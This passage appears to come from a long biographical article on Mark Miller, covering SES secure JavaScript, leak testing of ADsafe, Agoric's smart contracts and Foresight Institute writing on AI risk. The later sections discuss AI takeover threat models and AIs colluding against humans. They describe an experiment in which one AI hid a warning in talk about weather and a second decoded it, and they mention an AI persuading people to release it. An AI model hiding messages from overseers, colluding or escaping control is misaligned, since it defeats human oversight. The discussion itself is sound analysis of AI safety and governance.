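In ordinary JavaScript this arrangement would fail. Bill could use `change.__proto__` to reach the built-in object that all functions inherit from, then tamper with it to sabotage Alice's program or leave messages for Joan. Under SES that object is frozen, so Bill can't change it. Bill and Joan can still signal to each other through the count, since each call reports the new value, but Alice accepted that when she gave them both access to the counter.

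A practical drawback of SES is that it removes the clock and the random number generator by default. A hostile program can send hidden signals by, for example, keeping the processor busy, and code without a clock can't detect them. Most hosts don't need this protection and can restore both features, which Caja never removed.

A more annoying problem comes from a rule in the fifth edition itself. It is normally harmless for a library to create an array and give it its own version of the `join` method, but the rule makes this assignment fail if the shared original is frozen. The SES proposal calls the rule a mistake that TC39 can no longer undo, so SES has to work around it. Libraries that add methods to the built-in objects must do so before SES freezes them. Alice also has to freeze every object of her own that she gives to a plug-in, or the plug-in can alter it.

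### Testing for leaks

A host can also give away too much by accident. Taly, Miller and their colleagues give the example of a page that keeps a private log and lets outside code only add entries. The page then offers a second function, which stores a value at a numbered position. Neither function returns the log. But an attacker can pass the word "push" instead of a number, which replaces the log's routine for adding entries with the attacker's own. The next time anyone adds an entry, the attacker's routine runs with full access to the log.

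The team built a tool, ENCAP, to find such holes. It works on a simplified version of SES and treats a program as a set of logical facts about which variable may refer to which object. It then adds an attacker who can make any calls in any order, and derives a list of every object the attacker might obtain. The team proved mathematically that if a protected object isn't on that list, no attack within the model can reach it.

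They ran ENCAP on the ADsafe library, about 1,700 lines of code, and in under five and a half minutes it found a way for an advertisement to take over the entire page. ADsafe kept the real page elements under reserved names, and its filter rejected any script that used those names. But one library function let a script store its own code under any name it chose, including the reserved ones. The attack worked in Firefox, Chrome and Safari, although ADsafe had already been through several years of scrutiny. Yahoo repaired the library at once, and ENCAP found no leak in the repaired version.

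This undercuts West's case for ADsafe, because the attacking script obeyed all of the filter's rules. It doesn't show that Caja was safer. ENCAP produced many false alarms when the team ran it on Caja's own library, because it couldn't distinguish the many places where the library froze an object. The team also checked a JavaScript version of the mint and confirmed that outsiders can't reach the routine that subtracts money from a purse. A sound currency needs this, but it also needs correct arithmetic, which ENCAP doesn't check. No browser ran the simplified language directly, so the team wrote a script to imitate it, but they had no proof that the imitation was exact.

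### Use without a standard

In 2011 Taly and colleagues described SES as a proposal before TC39, and it still is one. It is at Stage 1 of a process that ends at Stage 4, so the committee has agreed to look at the problem but hasn't settled on a design. In the forum thread *What is the current status of SES, tinySES and Jessie?*, Kowal, who now works at Agoric, called the text "very stale" and said the champions planned to split it into one proposal for compartments and code loading and another, called Hardened JavaScript, for freezing. Farias's *Compartments* sets out the first of these, with Miller among the champions. That proposal reached Stage 1 in April 2020 and has not advanced since.

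SES is also available as an ordinary library, so programmers can use it without waiting for the committee. Its developers say in *SES* that most existing JavaScript libraries can run on it. Socket's *ses* listed about 278,000 weekly downloads in August 2026, though such figures include automatic installations by other software. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, uses SES to run plug-ins and to restrict the many outside libraries the wallet depends on. Moddable builds SES into its JavaScript engine for small devices.

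These uses differ from the advertisements that Caja was built around. A modern program may include hundreds of libraries written by strangers, and in 2018 somebody slipped code for stealing bitcoin into a popular one called event-stream. In an article that Agoric lists among its papers, Kate Sills argued that least authority would have prevented the attack.

### A contract for swapping assets

While still at Google, Miller returned to smart contracts. In 2013, *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*, which he wrote with Van Cutsem and Tulloh, proposed a platform that combined SES with Q's promises and with software for restoring a program after a crash. The three chose JavaScript because many people who aren't expert programmers already know it. They argued that if only specialists could write smart contracts, people would merely replace expensive lawyers with expensive programmers.

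Their main example is a 42-line contract that lets two people swap assets. Suppose Alice wants to buy 7 shares from Bob for 10 units of money. Whoever hands over their asset first might get nothing in return. The contract therefore creates two purses, one for money and one for shares, and tries to fill both.

| | Alice has | The contract holds | Bob has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10 money | nothing | 7 shares |
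| Both deposits succeed | nothing | 10 money, 7 shares | nothing |
| The swap goes through | 7 shares | nothing | 10 money |
| Or: a deposit fails, or somebody cancels first | 10 money | nothing | 7 shares |

Promises make this short to write. One promise succeeds only when both deposits have succeeded, and fails if either deposit fails. Until both succeed, Alice and Bob can each cancel, so neither has to wait forever for the other. Whichever of these events happens first decides the outcome for both of the contract's purses. The contract therefore can't pay Bob and also return his shares, and a later cancellation has no effect.

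Bob might try to deliver worthless shares that he invented. Before moving anything, the contract checks that his purse and the purse where Alice expects to receive the shares come from the same issuer. If they don't, the deposit fails and Alice gets her money back.

Alice and Bob still have to trust whoever controls the computer running the contract, since that person could change the program or take the assets. A blockchain reduces this problem by having many computers with different owners run the same contract and accept a result only when enough of them agree.

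SES turned out to suit blockchains because it had already removed programs' access to clocks and random numbers. The computers running a blockchain can agree only if a program gives the same result on all of them, and a program that uses a clock or a random number might not. E's message queues were also useful because they block the kind of attack that drained The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, in 2016. The attacker called the fund's withdrawal routine again before the first call had reduced the attacker's balance. This doesn't work if the second request has to wait in a queue until the first has finished.

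### Agoric

Miller, Dean Tribble, Brian Warner and Bill Tulloh announced their company, Agoric, on May 21, 2018. They planned a secure smart-contract language, based on JavaScript, that would work with any blockchain. Their first investors included Naval Ravikant, Polychain Capital and the company behind the cryptocurrency Zcash. Tribble became chief executive and Miller chief scientist. Agoric takes its name from the 1988 papers, which it presents as the foundation of its work.

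The company later developed its own blockchain and a library of ready-made contract parts for financial services. Its system increasingly runs on a version of Moddable's engine that can save a running program and restore it later, an ability that was the third element of the 2013 design.

Agoric's recent products are for moving money between blockchains. In late 2025, Agoric was promoting Fast USDC on its *Blog*, a service that transfers a digital dollar from Ethereum-compatible blockchains to the Cosmos network in under a minute. That August, Mihailescu (2025) announced in *Welcoming Abad Mian as Agoric’s New Head of Product* that the company had hired a manager who had run MetaMask's trading and staking services. Agoric's business is narrower than the computing markets that Miller and Drexler imagined. Its contracts trade assets for people, and the escalator auction has no obvious part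 in them. In July 2026 Agoric still listed Miller as its chief scientist.

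## The Foresight Institute and Miller's writing on AI risk

Miller returned to Xanadu in 1988 because he feared nanotechnology. A similar concern had led to the founding two years earlier of the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit that supports work on powerful new technologies. Its premise, as Miller described it in Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), is that people who anticipate a technology's dangers may be able to steer its development away from them. He called this a hypothesis that deserves scepticism, because reactions to a danger sometimes make things worse.

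Miller is a senior fellow at the institute. Its profile of him, *Mark Miller*, gives no start date and lists no duties. He gives talks, takes part in debates and writes with the institute's leaders, and was already doing so in 2017, while he still worked at Google.

That year, Christine Peterson, Miller and Allison Duettmann discussed in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* how humanity might survive advanced nanotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that exceeds humans at every intellectual task. Peterson co-founded Foresight, and Duettmann is now its chief executive. The three wanted to offer a range of options and invite more research, not to defend one strategy. But none of their options puts a single government, company or machine in charge.

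They argue, for example, that because a small laboratory could make a biological weapon, and eventually perhaps a nanotechnological one, preventing such attacks would take roughly as much monitoring as a surveillance state does. Governments that watch everyone tend to abuse that power. If citizens could watch the government in return, they could curb the abuse, but nobody would have any privacy. The paper's preferred option is an automated network whose parts also monitor each other and that reveals nothing to a human unless the data meet criteria everyone agreed on beforehand.

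All countries would have to switch on such a system at the same moment, since whoever finished first might be tempted to attack. Even a country that wanted peace might strike first if it feared a rival was about to. Peterson and colleagues admit they have no simple answer to this problem.

### Civilization as a superintelligence

Miller (2018) took the title of his talk for Foresight, *Civilization as relevant superintelligence*, from a heading in the 2017 paper. The paper's argument begins with a thought experiment that he and Drexler had published in 1988, in which someone passes problems into a box through a window and offers rewards for solving them. A box containing some algae and fish will solve very few, a box containing a person will solve more, and a box containing an industrial civilization will solve vastly more. By this test, civilization is already more intelligent than any of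 its members, and machines already supply part of that intelligence.

Civilization has no single goal. It consists of people, organisations and programs that make requests of each other. Those who are free to refuse usually agree only when they expect to benefit, so voluntary dealings tend to make somebody better off and nobody worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. The tendency is imperfect, but the paper concludes that civilization already largely serves human interests, and that strengthening it is more realistic than designing a replacement.

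Large institutions such as states and corporations can do things that no person can, and they don't work like human minds. Miller therefore thinks people already have experience of living with superintelligences. In the 2024 conversation he said that until a few hundred years ago these institutions were mostly "tools of terrible oppression". Then people invented ways of dividing power and recombining it under rules, such as the separation of powers, individual rights, auditing and double-entry bookkeeping. Miller wants AIs to enter this system as many separate players with different goals. Each would be in a small minority, so it would usually do best by cooperating with the others.

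Under this plan, nobody has to work out what is good for all of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* provoked Miller into much of this work, asked what goals to give an AI that might control the world. So did Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the research institute MIRI. Peterson and colleagues object that philosophers have disagreed about such questions for thousands of years and are unlikely to settle them in time. They prefer the approach of the US Constitution, whose framers tried to prevent tyranny instead of designing the best possible government. In a later talk, *Misdiagnosing AGI risk*, Miller again challenged the conventional account of the danger.

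The history is less reassuring than the 2017 paper suggests. The paper treats civilization as having largely passed the test of surviving alongside powerful institutions. But by Miller's own account, people suffered under those institutions for most of history before anyone found the remedies. The institutions also depended on human staff, who could strike, leak or disobey. An AI might need no staff, and it might act much faster than people could invent new remedies.

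The paper is more practical when it turns to individual requests. It borrows a list that Miller drew up with Bill Tulloh, later one of Agoric's founders, of six ways to keep an agent's decisions in line with what somebody asked it to do. The agent can be a person, a program or an AI. Suppose Alice asks an AI agent to book her a flight:

| Technique | What Alice does |
| --- | --- |
| Select the agent | Picks one with a good record |
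| Inspect its internals | Has an expert check its code |
| Allow actions | Gives it a payment card with a $600 limit |
| Explain the request | Tells it when she has to arrive |
| Reward cooperation | Pays it a fifth of whatever it saves below $600 |
| Monitor effects | Checks the booking and posts a review |

The card limit is an example of least authority, and it caps Alice's loss at $600. But suppose an airline offers the agent a $20 commission for choosing a $590 seat when a suitable one costs $400. The card limit allows either purchase, so without a reward from Alice, the agent gains by choosing the expensive seat. With the reward, it earns $40 for the cheap seat and only $22 for the expensive one, including the commission.

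### One AI against the rest

Checks and balances fail if one player can overpower all the others. Bostrom feared that the first AI to reach human level might improve so quickly that it would take control before it had any rivals. Peterson and colleagues agree that a sudden leap is both more likely and more dangerous than a gradual rise. They reply that designers who can control an AI well enough to give it good goals can also stop it from taking over, and that they should use that control to spread the breakthrough among many parties at once, so that no single AI can dominate.

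This doesn't quite follow. One team can set the goals of one AI, but a balance of power also requires the team to give up its lead, other parties to be ready to use what it gives them, and the resulting AIs not to join forces against people.

The three returned to the subject in a 182-page book, *Gaming the Future*, which the Foresight Institute describes as a guide to technologies for cooperating with humans and AIs. Duettmann (2024) later published a shorter version online under the same title. The book turns the paper's ideas into a general case for voluntary cooperation. People disagree about what is valuable, and future minds may disagree even more, so the book recommends rules that let each pursue its own ends and decline deals it dislikes.

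According to the book's chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, another reason to avoid building one supreme AI is that merely expecting a takeover could start a war. A nuclear power that thought a rival was about to build such an AI would have reason to attack first, even if the AI were impossible to build.

The chapter proposes tools for keeping a world of many AIs in balance. For example, developers could test their models on their own machines and send only the results to outside evaluators, who could then check compliance with safety standards without learning how the models work. But the chapter also describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues that casts doubt on such checks. The researchers gave an AI bad news about Microsoft that it wasn't supposed to reveal, and told it that it could talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest in Microsoft, it answered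 with a remark about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out the hidden warning. AIs that can pass messages this way could cooperate while appearing to keep each other in check, and the book concedes that people will need better tools for dealing with them.

In 2025 Miller and Yudkowsky debated these questions for four hours, with Peterson as moderator. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty banning everyone from building superintelligence. According to Foresight Institute's *ASI Risks*, Miller argued that a pause would make a single AI more likely to end up in control, which he considers the greatest danger. This could happen if one secret project ignored the ban while all its competitors obeyed. But a race without a ban could also have a single winner, especially if the 2017 paper is right that a sudden leap is more likely.

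### If humans have nothing to sell

Even if many AIs kept each other in check, they might leave humans without influence. According to the 2017 paper, civilization serves people because they have something to offer in exchange, which for most people is their work. Once AIs can do all of that work better, human skills will have little or no economic value.

Capital, however, would become more valuable. At a 5 percent return, $1,000 earns $50 a year. If the economy doubled every year and investments kept pace, the same $1,000 would earn $1,000. Someone with no job and no capital would earn nothing in either case.

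The paper's solution is Inheritance Day, which Drexler proposed in 1986. On one chosen day, everyone alive would receive an equal share of all the unclaimed resources in space, as property they could sell or invest. No current owner would lose anything. Since the distribution would happen only once, families couldn't gain by having more children. Peterson and colleagues propose holding most of each share in trust and releasing it gradually, because few people have experience managing capital. They cite a calculation by Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who funds work on AI risk, that a single galaxy would provide 50 star systems for every person alive. They concede that nobody has worked out how to define an equal share.

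It is also unclear who would enforce these property rights. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AIs take over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people could gradually lose their influence without any AI seizing power. A deed to a distant star has value only while courts and governments enforce it. Inheritance Day might therefore replace lost wages, but it wouldn't by itself make governments keep listening to people whose work they no longer need.

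The book's last chapter, Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game*, partly answers this. It predicts that competition will push most future activity down to subsistence, where minds earn only enough to keep going. It argues that this needn't involve suffering, since an unhappy mind has no advantage at intellectual work. Humans who preferred a comfortable life could live in pockets of surplus that might be far larger than today's world. For this to last, everyone powerful enough to overthrow the rules must expect to do better by keeping them.

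That gives AIs a reason to respect each other's property, but it is less clear why they would respect the property of humans who had little to trade and couldn't defend themselves. About half an hour of the 2025 debate is about this problem, including how coalitions might exclude humans and what bargaining power might prevent that.

### Insecure foundations

Peterson and colleagues treat computer security as a prerequisite for all of these proposals, because other systems can hold a released AI to agreed rules only if it can't break into them. They say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, including the capabilities on which Miller based E. The main obstacle is that people have already built trillions of dollars' worth of software without them.

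Miller's favourite example of secure software is seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal mathematical proof of its security. If the proof is sound, it holds against any attacker, however intelligent, including an AGI. But it assumes that the hardware works as designed, and a manufacturer could have built in a trap door. The paper describes a chip that would make such tampering detectable, and estimates that it would be at least ten times slower than a normal one. Buyers usually reject security measures that add even 3 percent overhead. A proof also can't prevent an AI from persuading somebody to let it out. The three couldn't rule this out, but they doubted that people would be so gullible.

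They hoped that secure software would spread as personal computers had, by growing alongside the older technology before replacing it. They listed SES as a candidate. They also thought blockchains were promising, because thieves attack blockchain programs so relentlessly that the weak ones fail early. If the change came too late, they expected attackers to build software that could discover new flaws while in contact with its target. They wrote that existing systems would not survive such attacks, which would probably come before AGI.

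Miller gave a similar warning at a Foresight workshop in October 2022. According to the institute's summary of his talk, in *Computational Markets & Agoric Systems*, the need for human effort still limited attacks on insecure systems, but AI was already changing this.

The evidence from 2026 supports him. In April Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. That June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. This fits the 2022 warning well but doesn't confirm the more dramatic forecast of 2017, since the world still runs on the software whose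 collapse the paper predicted, and the paper did not discuss the possibility that defenders might get the new tools first.

Such a head start may be short. In 2024 Miller argued that keeping dangerous knowledge secret helps only briefly, because developers can't control what people do with open-source models. He wanted defences that would still work when everyone had the knowledge, and he encouraged his audience to build more open-source AI. But in the same conversation he said that attackers have the advantage against nearly all the software in use. Until secure systems replace that software, more capable open models could help attackers most.

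Users can also undo a secure system's protection by approving something they don't understand. Foresight's Norm Hardy Prize rewards research on this problem. Hardy, who built the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, is best known for describing the "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its permissions. In his example, a compiler was allowed to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told it to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

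Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize* lists Pardis Emami-Naeini, Lorrie Faith Cranor and Yuvraj Agarwal as the 2025 winners. They developed a label that tells buyers how a smart-home device handles their data and whether it gets security updates, and their work influenced a US government labelling programme. Miller calls the prize's subject "an alignment problem in the small", because it is about whether the actions people authorise will do what they intended. The label helps people choose a device, but the harder problem Miller describes comes later, when the device asks its owner for permission to do something.
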